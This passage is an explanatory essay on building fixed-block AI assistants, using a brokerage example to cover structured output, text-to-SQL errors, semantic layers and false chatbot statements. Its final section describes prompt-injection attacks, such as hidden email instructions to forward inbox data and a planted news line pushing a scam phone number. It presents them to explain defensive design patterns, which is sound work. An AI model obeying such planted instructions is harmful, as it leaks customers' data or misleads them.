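The path identifies the faulty field, so the model can correct it without rewriting everything else. According to A2UI's *Roadmap*, the project's software kits for agents run this check before anything reaches the customer's device.

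Version 1.0 also tightens the renderer's rules. According to A2UI's *v1.0 Evolution Guide*, the renderer does not draw a component unless the component or its surface specifies a catalog, and a catalog can limit which components may contain which others. The brokerage could use these limits to stop the model from placing a "Confirm trade" button inside a chart.

A2UI's *v1.0 A2A Extension*, which covers the use of A2UI over a protocol that connects agents, requires a program that receives a list of messages to continue processing the list even if one message fails. If a chart and its risk warning arrive in separate messages, the chart can therefore appear without the warning. A brokerage that must show the warning should build it into the chart component.

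### From structured output to prompts

A2UI has changed its approach to enforcing the schema. Version 0.8 relied on structured output, meaning a model's strict JSON mode or function calling. Version 0.9 puts the schema into the prompt, asks the model for matching JSON and validates the result. A2UI's *Evolution Guide* explains that the old format fitted the limited schema features of structured output but often confused models. The same text component shows the difference, with version 0.8 first:

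```json
{"id": "title", "component": {"Text": {"text": {"literalString": "Hello"}}}}

{"id": "title", "component": "Text", "text": "Hello"}
```

According to the version 0.9 specification from A2UI (2025), catalogs can be richer and easier to read because they no longer have to fit the limits of structured output, and developers can replace one part of the schema without changing the rest. The main disadvantage is that validation is more complex. Since nothing strictly constrains the model, the system has to find errors and then fix them or request a correction.

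The change left the renderer's limits in place, so a component outside the catalog still cannot appear. However, more records fail, which leads to more retries and longer waits. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a readable format when a catalog has dozens of nested components. A brokerage whose blocks each have a handful of settings gains less, and it can still use constrained decoding.

The roadmap now lists version 1.0 as current, both 0.9 versions as previous and 0.8 as deprecated. In July 2026, InfoQ (2026) still listed 0.9.1 as the production release and 1.0 as a release candidate. Version 1.0 keeps the cycle of prompting, generating and validating.

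A2UI can also serve as a stricter fixed-block system than the example above. In CopilotKit's *Fixed Schema A2UI*, developers design the layout once and the agent's tool supplies only the data, so the model doesn't compose the screen. A2UI's roadmap includes support for "decision models", which answer fixed questions about layouts that developers defined in advance. The A2UI project expects this to make layout decisions up to 80 times faster. AG2, by contrast, has the model write conversational text first, then a marker, then the A2UI messages. A fixed-block assistant built on AG2 would have to discard everything before the marker.

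### Portal UX Agent

Portal UX Agent, the Microsoft system behind the equations *c* = *f*(*s*) and *y* = *g*(*c*), lets the model decide somewhat more. The model acts as a planner, picking a page template and filling its slots with components, each with a type and a set of properties. The result *c* must satisfy the schema Σ, which Li and colleagues write as *c* ⊨ Σ. The planner is only prompted to follow the schema, so the guarantee comes from the validator and the renderer.

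Li and colleagues tested the system on descriptions of dashboards, boards and content portals. They combined a language model's ratings with an automatic score:

AutoScore = 0.35 *coverage* + 0.20 *properties* + 0.15 *layout* + 0.10 *data* + 0.10 *accessibility* + 0.10 *performance*

Coverage is the share of requested parts that appear on the page, and "data" measures whether the content has a proper source. The weights suit page design better than finance. A page that scored zero on data and perfectly on everything else would still get 0.90.

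The system's average scores, presumably out of 5, were 4.33 for correctness, 4.22 for fidelity to the requested interface, 4.61 for composition, 4.39 for resilience and 4.56 for clarity, with an overall mean of 4.42. It typically erred by using a generic component instead of a specialised one or by leaving out small pieces of text. Li and colleagues also had a model write page code freely, and report that it failed more often and produced malformed pages and elements that people with disabilities could not use. They give no figures for that comparison, so the study shows that the design works but not how much safer it is than free code. They also don't give the number of test cases, but all five averages are multiples of 1/18, which would fit as few as 18 ratings each.

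### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A model that has to answer in JSON might choose worse answers, which would weaken the case for fixed blocks. *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam and colleagues, made this worry prominent in 2024. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts their result at a 10 to 30 per cent loss in reasoning performance under strict formats. Dottxt, the company that makes the constrained decoding software Outlines, replied to Tam and colleagues in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained tests had not used equivalent conditions. In 2025 Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, can solve fewer problems.

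Experiments by Lee and colleagues from 2026 separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of masking tokens. They gave ten models 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered freely, then in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. The table shows average accuracy in free text and the change in percentage points under a required format.

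| Model | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | Constrained decoding as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
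| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open, meaning that anyone can download them, and all six lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, which lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average when the prompts were otherwise identical. Constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6 points. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The large drop for GPT-5.4 nano under constrained decoding comes from formats other than JSON, above all XML, where its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points. With constrained JSON, its scores on the three tests changed by −2.0, +2.2 and +4.4 points. A brokerage that uses JSON with a recent closed model is therefore unlikely to lose much accuracy because of the format itself.

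Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that constrained decoding cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the schema must permit the right answer. The restriction then changes the probability of the right answer from *P* to

*P* / *Z*\*,

where *Z*\* is the product of the *Z* values at each token of that answer. No *Z* exceeds 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. If a model writes the right record with a probability of 0.76 and *Z*\* is 0.95, constrained decoding raises it to 0.80. If the schema excludes the right answer, as in the inflation example, the probability falls to zero.

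The tests used open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. In one task, each model had to join the last letters of several names. It first reasoned in free text, and then a second model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer. Constraining that extraction raised accuracy for all six models in the comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 86.8 to 89.9 per cent.

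The two studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether masking hurts. Nguyen and colleagues held the reasoning fixed and restricted only the answer, whereas Lee and colleagues restricted everything the model wrote, including its working. Nguyen and colleagues also marked a correct answer wrong if the software could not extract it, so constrained decoding raised scores by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted outputs for the answer and gave credit for it. The stricter scoring is more realistic for a fixed-block assistant, because the renderer cannot use a record that it fails to parse.

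### Reasoning before filling in the record

The results in the table come from models with their hidden reasoning switched off. A model writes its output in order, so if the record comes first, the model has to fill in a value before it has done any reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) calls this premature serialization. In its tests on mathematics, accuracy recovered whenever the model could reason freely before submitting a structured answer. This held for JSON requested in the prompt, for a provider's JSON mode and for function calls. Models with spare capacity did not need the extra step, but forcing weaker ones to call a function at once could be catastrophic for accuracy.

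Suppose the customer asks on 20 June, "How have my technology shares done since the start of April?" The chart offers `quarter_to_date`, but the model has to infer that April begins a quarter that is still running. If it can first write a sentence or two explaining this, `quarter_to_date` becomes the likely next token. If it has to fill in `period` immediately, it may choose `year_to_date` because that is the more common answer.

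Developers can make room for this in several ways:

- They can add a `reason` field to the record. It has to come before the settings, because a reason written afterwards cannot influence them.
- They can make two calls, one that reasons in free text and one that turns the result into a record.
- They can let the model reason freely in a single call and switch on constrained decoding when it writes an agreed marker.
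- They can use a model with built-in hidden reasoning.

The best method depends on the model. In the letters task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0 per cent with constrained JSON that included a `reason` field and 89.9 per cent with two calls and a constrained answer. Qwen3-8B did better with the field, scoring 78.4 per cent against 72.4 per cent with two calls. Lee and colleagues also had models write longer texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Writing first and formatting in a second call reduced the loss in quality for Qwen3-32B from 6.8 points to 0.5, but nearly doubled it for SmolLM3 3B with hidden reasoning on, from 6.5 to 12.9 points.

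A fixed-block assistant must never display the model's reasoning, since it is free text. The software passes only the settings to the renderer and discards the rest or stores it in a log for developers.

The extra step takes time and money on every request, and most requests may not need it. The experiments used mathematics, science and logic puzzles, which demand far more reasoning than matching "this year" to `year_to_date`. However, some customer questions need several steps of inference. Models got such questions wrong most often in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so free reasoning is most likely to help there. A brokerage could send plain questions straight to the record and reserve the slower route for questions with indirect dates, comparisons or conditions.

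## Filling the blocks with data, and the false statements this prevents

Blocks prevent invented facts only when their values come from a data source. If the model writes a figure itself, the record can pass every check and still display a false figure.

### Typed and bound values

Suppose the brokerage has a card that shows a customer's return for the year. A2UI lets the model type the figure:

```json
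{"id": "return", "component": "Text", "text": "14%"}
```

It also lets the model point to a place where the application keeps the figure:

```json
{"id": "return", "component": "Text",
 "text": {"path": "/performance/year_to_date"}}
```

If the true return is 9 per cent, the card with the typed figure shows 14 per cent and the card with the path shows 9 per cent. The customer cannot tell which kind of card is on the screen.

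Both cards are valid because `text` accepts a literal value, a path or a function call. Validation checks that the value has one of these forms, but not whether it is true. The specification's sample error message is for an integer in a field that takes a string or a path, but the string "14%" would pass even if the figure were wrong.

A path is no guarantee either. It points into the surface's data model, a store of values that the agent's server also fills:

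```json
{"updateDataModel": {"surfaceId": "answer_1",
  "path": "/performance/year_to_date", "value": "14%"}}
```

If the model writes this message, the card still shows a guess. If ordinary code on the server writes it after reading the firm's records, the card shows real data. The two messages look identical, so developers have to make sure the model cannot write to the data model. The simplest way is to give the block no field for a value, as in the brokerage's comparison chart.

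Calculations need the same care. If a model reads two correct balances and writes the percentage change between them, the model has produced that figure itself, even though both balances came from the database. Stored data can also contain text that a model wrote. If the firm has a model summarise analysts' reports overnight and saves the summaries, a card that displays them the next morning is still showing the model's free text.

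### Titles, captions and labels

A2UI's Basic Catalog has a Text component that accepts any string. Button labels are Text components, and the agent also supplies the error messages on a form as strings. The model can write a sentence in any of these places.

The model can still write a false claim about correctly bound data. For example, a chart might correctly show technology shares up 9 per cent and the index up 12 per cent, under a title the model wrote, "Your technology shares beat the market". A2UI's `formatString` function also lets the model combine its own words with a bound value in one sentence, such as "You earned `${/performance/year_to_date}`, well ahead of the index". The software would fill in the correct percentage, but the comparison with the index would still be false.

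Developers can avoid this by writing the titles themselves, with gaps for the settings, such as "Technology shares and S&P 500, 1 January to 20 June". If the title should show which did better, ordinary code can compare the two returns and insert "ahead of", "behind" or "level with". A firm that defines its own catalog can leave out the general Text component, then check the catalog for any other field that lets the model write unrestricted text.

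A few fields have to accept such strings. If a customer asks for the price of one company's shares, the model has to pass on the company's name, and no short list covers every company. The software can use the string to search the firm's list of securities and then display the name it finds there instead of the model's string.

### Who writes the query

Most business data sits in databases that programs read with queries in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose a customer asks, "What did I get in dividends last year?" The brokerage's developers could have written this query in advance:

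```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM dividends
WHERE customer_id = :customer
  AND status = 'paid'
  AND pay_date >= :start
  AND pay_date < :end;
```

The words with colons are placeholders. The software fills in the customer from the login and works out the two dates from the period the model chose. The model never receives the query and cannot change what the query adds up.

The other option is to let the model write the SQL, a task known as text-to-SQL. The model receives the question and a description of the tables, and writes a new query each time. It can then attempt any question the data could answer, including ones the developers did not foresee. With fixed queries, a developer has to write another query for each new kind of question.

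### True numbers that answer a different question

Suppose the model writes the dividend query and leaves out the line `status = 'paid'`. The table also holds $260 in payments that the brokerage credited by mistake and later reversed, so the card shows $1,240 when the customer received $980. The $1,240 is the correct total of all the table's entries for that year, not a number the model invented, and it would be the right answer to a question about payments before corrections. The database gives no warning because it runs any valid SQL query.

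*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives a similar case from a test database for car dealers. A manager for the western region asked, "What was service revenue last month?" The model's query ran, but it included unfinished repairs, non-retail customers, inactive dealers and every other region. The figure was therefore too broad and drew on data the manager had no right to see.

People make such mistakes too. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test question about school enrolment in grades 1 through 12. The official answer used a column called "Enrollment (K-12)", which also counts kindergarten.

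Models' queries seem to go wrong most often in their filters, the conditions that decide which rows count. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) sorts 288 queries in which a model misread the question. Of these, 129 had wrong filters, 44 had wrong links between tables, and 31 had the wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) examines the errors of a much stronger model, most of which came from ambiguous questions. Of the 20 errors caused by the model itself, 12 were missing filters or similar mismatches with the data, much like the dividend example.

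An ambiguous question can have two correct answers. Suppose a customer invested $9,000 in one share, which gained 10 per cent, and $1,000 in another, which gained 40 per cent. The average of the two gains is 25 per cent, but the customer's money grew by 13 per cent. A model asked for the "average return" has to pick one. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) calls this a silent choice if the model doesn't tell the user about it. A fixed-block assistant gives the model no place to mention the alternative, as it could in a chat, so developers have to choose the definition and print it on the block, for example "weighted by amount invested".

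### How accurate model-written queries are

The usual tests run the model's query and a reference query on the same database and count the answer as correct if the results match. BIRD, one of the most widely used, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases with realistic, untidy contents. Data engineers and students scored 92.96 per cent on it (the BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*), and the AskData system scored 83.40 per cent (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *MEM-SQL*).

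Spider 2.0 uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can exceed 100 lines. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 17.0 per cent of Spider 2.0's tasks in the original study, against 73.0 per cent on BIRD. By May 2026, the best entry on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* leaderboard had reached 90.31 per cent on the version hosted on Snowflake, a commercial data platform. That version comes with prepared documentation for each database.

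Memorised answers could explain some of this progress. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the question and the name of the database, and it reproduced between 48 and 92 per cent of the reference queries word for word, depending on the test. When they let it explore the databases with a tool, it correctly answered 77.3 per cent of 796 BIRD questions and 97.4 per cent of 227 new questions about databases published after its training. Memory therefore cannot be the main reason for its success. But the new questions were easier than BIRD's, and each BIRD question comes with an expert's hint, which a brokerage customer would not supply.

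The reference answers are also unreliable. Jin and colleagues had SQL experts check 498 examples from BIRD and 121 from Spider 2.0, and found errors in 52.8 per cent of the BIRD examples and 62.8 per cent of the Spider 2.0 examples. After the experts corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, the CHESS system's score rose from 62 to 81 per cent, moving it from seventh to first among 16 systems, while other scores fell. The experts checked an earlier version of Spider 2.0, whose reference queries XLANG Lab revised in October 2025. Small differences on either leaderboard therefore mean little, and a firm needs to test a model on its own database with answers its staff have verified.

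Even 97.4 per cent accuracy leaves about one wrong query in forty, and questions with a false or missing premise add to the errors. For *PremiseSQL* (2026), Lin, Li and colleagues wrote 1,800 flawed questions, such as one about "the person with id 5" for a database that has no table of persons. A typical response is to assume that the user means an actor and write a query that runs. With ordinary instructions, the 16 models tested recognised 32 per cent of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49 per cent.

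When Lin and colleagues warned the models in the prompt that a question might contain an error, GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate rose from 42 to 72 per cent, and it still wrote queries for 96 per cent of the sound questions. When they told it that every question was flawed, it recognised 93 per cent of the flaws but wrote queries for only 35 per cent of the sound questions. A model cannot make this kind of guess inside a fixed query, because the developer chose the table when writing it.

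One compromise between fixed and free queries is to have a model adapt queries that people have already verified, as in MEM-SQL. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,600 requests that resembled earlier ones. Average accuracy across six models rose from 37.1 to 50.0 per cent, and the best model reached 57.5 per cent. Requests that combined parts of several old queries remained difficult.

LuthorSQL limits the model more strictly. The model chooses tables, columns, calculations and filters from lists, so it cannot name a column that does not exist or make up a filter value. Ordinary software then turns the choices into SQL. With a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters, LuthorSQL still scored only 68.0 per cent on BIRD's test set and 43.5 per cent on the hardest questions there. Some questions needed queries that cannot be built from its lists. In many others, the model presumably chose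 valid options that did not fit the question, the same kind of error as choosing the wrong benchmark for the brokerage's chart.

### Semantic layers

Many queries are wrong because the tables do not contain the knowledge needed to write them correctly. For example, the dividends table does not show that "dividends received" excludes reversed payments. A semantic layer records this knowledge in a shared set of definitions, which specify how to calculate each figure, which rows to include, and how the tables are related.

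*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use a semantic layer. A firm can put the layer's definitions into the model's prompt as a document, and the model must then apply them correctly. Alternatively, the model can pick a figure and a grouping from the layer, such as dividends by month, and ordinary software writes the SQL.

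Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested the document with three models on 100 questions about a retail database. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, tested the software with two models on 11 insurance questions, each repeated 20 times. Pillai tested one model on 40 questions about US vehicle-safety records, comparing plain table descriptions, definitions in the prompt, and definitions that software enforces by checking each query and sending faulty ones back.

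| Test | Tables only | Definitions in the prompt | Software applies the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev | 45.5–50.5% | 67.7–68.7% | not tested |
| Pillai | 65% | 68% | 100% |
| Ganz and Perigaud | 84.1–90.0% | not tested | 98.2–100% |

The definitions helped in all three tests, and accuracy came close to 100 per cent in the two that let software apply them. The size of the gain is less certain. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, and Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs. Both companies make semantic layers. Pillai's comparison also favoured the enforced version in one respect, because only that version received the rule about which data each user may see. The others broke this rule on 25 to 33 per cent of the vehicle-safety questions.

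Pillai also tested the limits of enforcement with 40 deliberately difficult questions. Across four models, no query left out a required filter or returned data the user had no right to see, because software checked for both. The software did not reliably catch figures that nobody had defined. When asked about year-over-year change, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula in all three runs. Llama 3.3, a weaker model, also passed every check on filters and access, but only 25 per cent of its results were right.

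A semantic layer can answer only the questions its definitions cover. In the first round of Ganz and Perigaud's test, three of the 11 questions needed more links between tables than the layer supported, and it answered none of them. It answered the other eight correctly every time. After a model added three new tables, the layer covered all 11. Ganz and Perigaud note that a question outside the layer produces an error message, whereas a model that writes its own SQL tends to produce a plausible wrong answer.

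When software writes the SQL, a semantic layer limits the model's queries in the same way that a catalog limits what it can put on the screen. The model can only select from a list. With 24 definitions, made up of ten figures, eight groupings and six periods, it can choose among 480 queries. This would be a reasonable way for the brokerage to support many more questions without letting the model write SQL. The model could still pick the wrong figure, such as dividends announced instead of dividends paid.

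### What reviewers can approve in advance

Suppose the brokerage expands its comparison chart to five choices of account, 12 sectors, eight benchmarks and six periods. The model can then request

5 × 12 × 8 × 6 = 2,880

versions of the chart. One way to express this is in bits, where one bit is a single choice between two options. Since log₂ 2,880 ≈ 11.5, choosing a version takes about 11.5 bits. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each version would finish in 24 hours of work.

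For comparison, take a free-text reply of 200 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token is a choice worth up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the reply can hold up to

200 × 16.6 ≈ 3,300 bits,

which corresponds to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. This is an upper limit, because nearly all of those replies are gibberish. But even if only four tokens made sense at each step, there would be 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, sensible replies. Nobody can read them in advance, so a firm can only test a sample and hope that the rest are similar.

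A choice can do harm even when it involves only a few bits. A block that tells a customer whether an order went through involves one bit, and showing the wrong version could be expensive. But reviewers can examine both versions and the code that selects between them.

Reviewers approve the template and the query behind it rather than the finished charts, because prices change all day and every customer has different holdings. They can run the query on test accounts for which they have worked out the right answer by hand. One test account might start the year with $10,000, receive a deposit of $5,000 and end with $15,000. A query that counted the deposit as profit would report a gain of 50 per cent, although the investments earned nothing. Other test accounts could include one with a share split, one opened in June, and one with no technology shares. Once the query passes, it applies the same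 calculation to every customer. If a model wrote a new query for each request, reviewers would have no fixed query to test and approve in advance.

### Invented facts

The model cannot put an invented figure on the screen if the values come from a data source, developers write the titles, and the query is fixed. If the model writes the query instead, it still cannot invent figures, but the query may return figures for a different question from the one the user asked. Better models or a semantic layer make this error rarer but do not eliminate it.

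Free-text answers still contain many false statements. Journalists from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information, in 20 per cent of the answers. In August 2025, OpenAI reported lower rates for ordinary ChatGPT requests. With web search on, 11.6 per cent of GPT-5's answers contained a major factual error, and 4.8 per cent did when the model reasoned first.

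These rates come from 2025 models and broad questions, so they do not predict how often a current model would misstate a customer's return when given the right figure. But even a low rate can mean many errors at a large bank. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that leading models give answers free of hallucinations 98 per cent of the time, a figure he offered as a remark rather than a measurement, and that this is too low for a bank. The bank's assistant Erica handles two million interactions a day, and 2 per cent of those would be 40,000.

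A fixed-block assistant also makes mistakes, because the model can misread the request. But the blocks prevent the errors a model can introduce when it writes the answer. A chatbot that looks up the customer's data can make both kinds of error.

### Promises the company never authorised

A model that writes freely can offer a refund or discount that the company does not give. A strict fixed-block assistant prevents this because the company supplies every sentence about terms and prices. The assistant can still show a promise that the company stored by mistake, or show correct terms to the wrong customer.

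*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a February 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal, shows why the difference matters. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which said customers could not claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the lower fare, but the airline refused.

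Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, though the case has become a standard example of the danger of generative chatbots. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, before most companies had language models in customer service, so the false answer may well have been written in advance. Fixed blocks would not have prevented such an answer. Data binding could have, if the chatbot and the policy page had displayed the same paragraph from one database. That paragraph might still have been wrong, but the chatbot and the page could not have contradicted each other.

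### Unlicensed advice

Many countries require a licence to give personal investment advice. A model that chats about a customer's portfolio can easily start giving such advice, for instance by suggesting that the customer sell some technology shares. A fixed-block assistant cannot display that suggestion unless the firm has built a block for it. If the firm wants to show recommendations, such as its analysts' "buy" and "sell" ratings, its lawyers can check the block, the wording and the source of the ratings before launch.

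The block therefore stops the model from giving advice in its own words. It makes implied advice rarer but doesn't eliminate it, since a customer who asks whether to sell may still read an answer into a chart.

### Harmful or manipulative text

The model in a strict fixed-block assistant also cannot write insults, instructions for self-harm, or flattery that pushes someone to trade more. The assistant can still display harmful text from other sources, such as an abusive customer review or a pushy message written by the firm's marketing department. Approved text can also do harm if it appears at the wrong moment.

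The chatbot Tessa illustrates what happens when generated text is added to approved text. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers had written its replies in advance, and it led users through a fixed programme about body image. In a trial with several hundred women, those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

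In 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, published some of Tessa's answers. The answers included advice to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Such advice is common in diet guides but can be dangerous for people with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline within days and said it had neither known about nor approved the new feature.

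The trial had tested only prewritten replies, so its results no longer applied once Tessa could write its own. When the researchers read early conversations with the prewritten version, they found that it sometimes responded with cheerful encouragement to messages it had failed to understand, including distressing ones. Prewritten text prevented Tessa from giving new diet advice, but it could not ensure that an approved reply suited the person who received it.

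## Protection against prompt injection and data theft

A brokerage assistant is more useful if its model can read news articles, customers' reviews of funds and emails from companies whose shares the customers own. It is also easier to attack, because outsiders write these texts and any of them may contain a prompt injection. Restricting the model to predefined output blocks means an attacker gains much less by fooling it, although the model is just as easy to fool.

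### What an attacker can gain

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for the recipient's email assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". A brokerage chatbot meets all three conditions if it has access to the customer's holdings, reads news articles, and can show links or images.

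Prompt injections don't have to look like commands. In 2025, security researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that was written as an ordinary work email about a company restructuring. The email stated that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked in half of the tests with one user request.

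An attacker could plant a line in a news article telling AI assistants to warn readers that their account is at risk and give them a phone number to call. A chatbot that reads the article might repeat the warning and the number in the brokerage's own window, where the customer has good reason to trust them. In a fixed-block assistant, the record for the comparison chart has no field that could hold a phone number. At worst, the model picks a different one of the 2,880 versions of the expanded chart, none of which contains the attacker's words. If the model can also send emails or place trades, the planted line could still trigger those actions.

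### Choosing an action without reading the result

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build assistants that resist these attacks. The action-selector pattern is the closest to a fixed-block assistant. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions, and the software never sends the results back to the model. The paper compares this to a "switch" statement, which runs one of several listed pieces of code depending on a value. Its example is a customer-service chatbot whose three actions are fetching a link to the customer's last order, pointing the customer to the password settings, and pointing the customer to the payment settings. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with gaps for the model to fill.

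For the brokerage's chart, the model turns the request *s* into the record *c* = *f*(*s*), and only the renderer receives the fetched data *d*. An instruction hidden in *d* therefore cannot change the model's choice. A general-purpose agent works in a loop, reading the result of its first action before it chooses the second. Its second choice is therefore *f*(*s*, *d*), and whoever wrote part of *d* can influence it.

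Another of the six patterns, plan-then-execute, lets a model process the results of its actions but makes it commit to a list of actions beforehand. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add another action, but it can change the email's text. The action-selector pattern would prevent both, because no model would read the calendar.

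Developers can undo this separation by accident. In the brokerage, a follow-up such as "And last year?" is safe if the software sends the model only the previous record. A2UI's `sendDataModel` option, however, sends the surface's data along with the follow-up. If the data include headlines from a news feed and the agent passes them to the model, the model receives text written by outsiders.

The pattern also limits what an assistant can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a computer assistant asked to find all tax-related PDF files and move them to a folder. A model that cannot read the files cannot judge which ones concern tax, so the developers would have to build that search into a predefined command. Similarly, the brokerage's assistant could show the latest articles about a company but not pick out the favourable ones.

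### Why filters and training give no such guarantee

A filter tries to recognise injections before they reach the model. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of them, and an attacker sends 300 different versions. If each version had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Real attackers can do better than this, because they can study which versions fail and adjust the next ones. The filter must also let harmless text through. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would block 10,000 of every million harmless articles.

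OpenAI reports that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring email. To catch one, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

Training the model to ignore injections has a similar weakness. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) notes that trained models often do well on fixed tests but fail when attackers tailor their attacks to the defence. Developers can also mark untrusted text with special symbols or add a warning to the prompt. Both practices are useful, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that they create no hard security boundary.

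In the action-selector pattern, the software runs only actions on a predefined list, even if an attacker controls the model completely. The protection therefore doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and a firm can confirm it by reading the program, without testing any injections.

The guarantee only rules out actions that are not on the list. If the list includes "sell all holdings", a customer who pastes in a malicious prompt could trigger a sale. The guarantee also does not ensure that the model picks the right action from the list. Filters and training can still help with that. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining them with fixed limits, because fixed limits alone may make an assistant less useful than people want.

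### A furniture shop's chatbot

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop whose chatbot answers questions about prices and opening hours, and can also file returns or cancel orders. The shop's staff write the texts the chatbot looks up, so the main danger comes from what customers type. An attacker could trick a customer into pasting a prompt that makes the chatbot fetch the customer's data and send it out through a link or an image. A prankster could get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

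The shop could add a classifier that rejects every message unrelated to furniture. But the classifier makes a single decision about the whole message, so an attacker can combine a question about sofas with the injection.

A stricter design uses an allow-list of requests. The software compares each message with the approved requests, for example by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and goes ahead only if one is similar enough. Suppose the list contains "What are the measurements of this sofa?" and the minimum similarity is 0.80. "How wide is this sofa?" might score 0.90 and be answered, while "Will this fit through my front door?" might score 0.65 and be refused, although the same measurements would have answered it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such false refusals whenever a customer asks something reasonable that the developers did not think of.

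An attacker can still craft a message whose embedding is close to that of an approved request. This achieves little if the software runs the stored request and ignores the customer's wording, since the shop presumably approved only safe requests. Lowering the minimum similarity to 0.60 would let the front-door question through, but it would also match more messages to the wrong request.

### Removing the user's prompt before the reply

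Sometimes a firm wants a model to write up the result, for instance as a short summary. The customer's message could then contain instructions for the summary. In the context-minimization pattern, the software deletes the message once it is no longer needed, so the model writes the summary without seeing it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for the latest offers. The software runs the query and removes the message, including the demand for a discount. The model then writes its reply from the offers alone.

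An injection can survive the deletion if an intermediate step allows free text. In another of their cases, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. The software deletes the patient's message, but the summary may repeat an instruction from it. One remedy is to delete the summary too, but this makes the explanation less responsive to what the patient described. Another is to record the symptoms in a structured form with no free-text fields that could carry an injection.

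A strict fixed-block assistant goes further, since no model writes the reply at all.

### Passing on numbers instead of text

The action-selector pattern does not work when the answer depends on what outsiders wrote. If a customer asks which of three funds has the best reviews, some model has to read the reviews.

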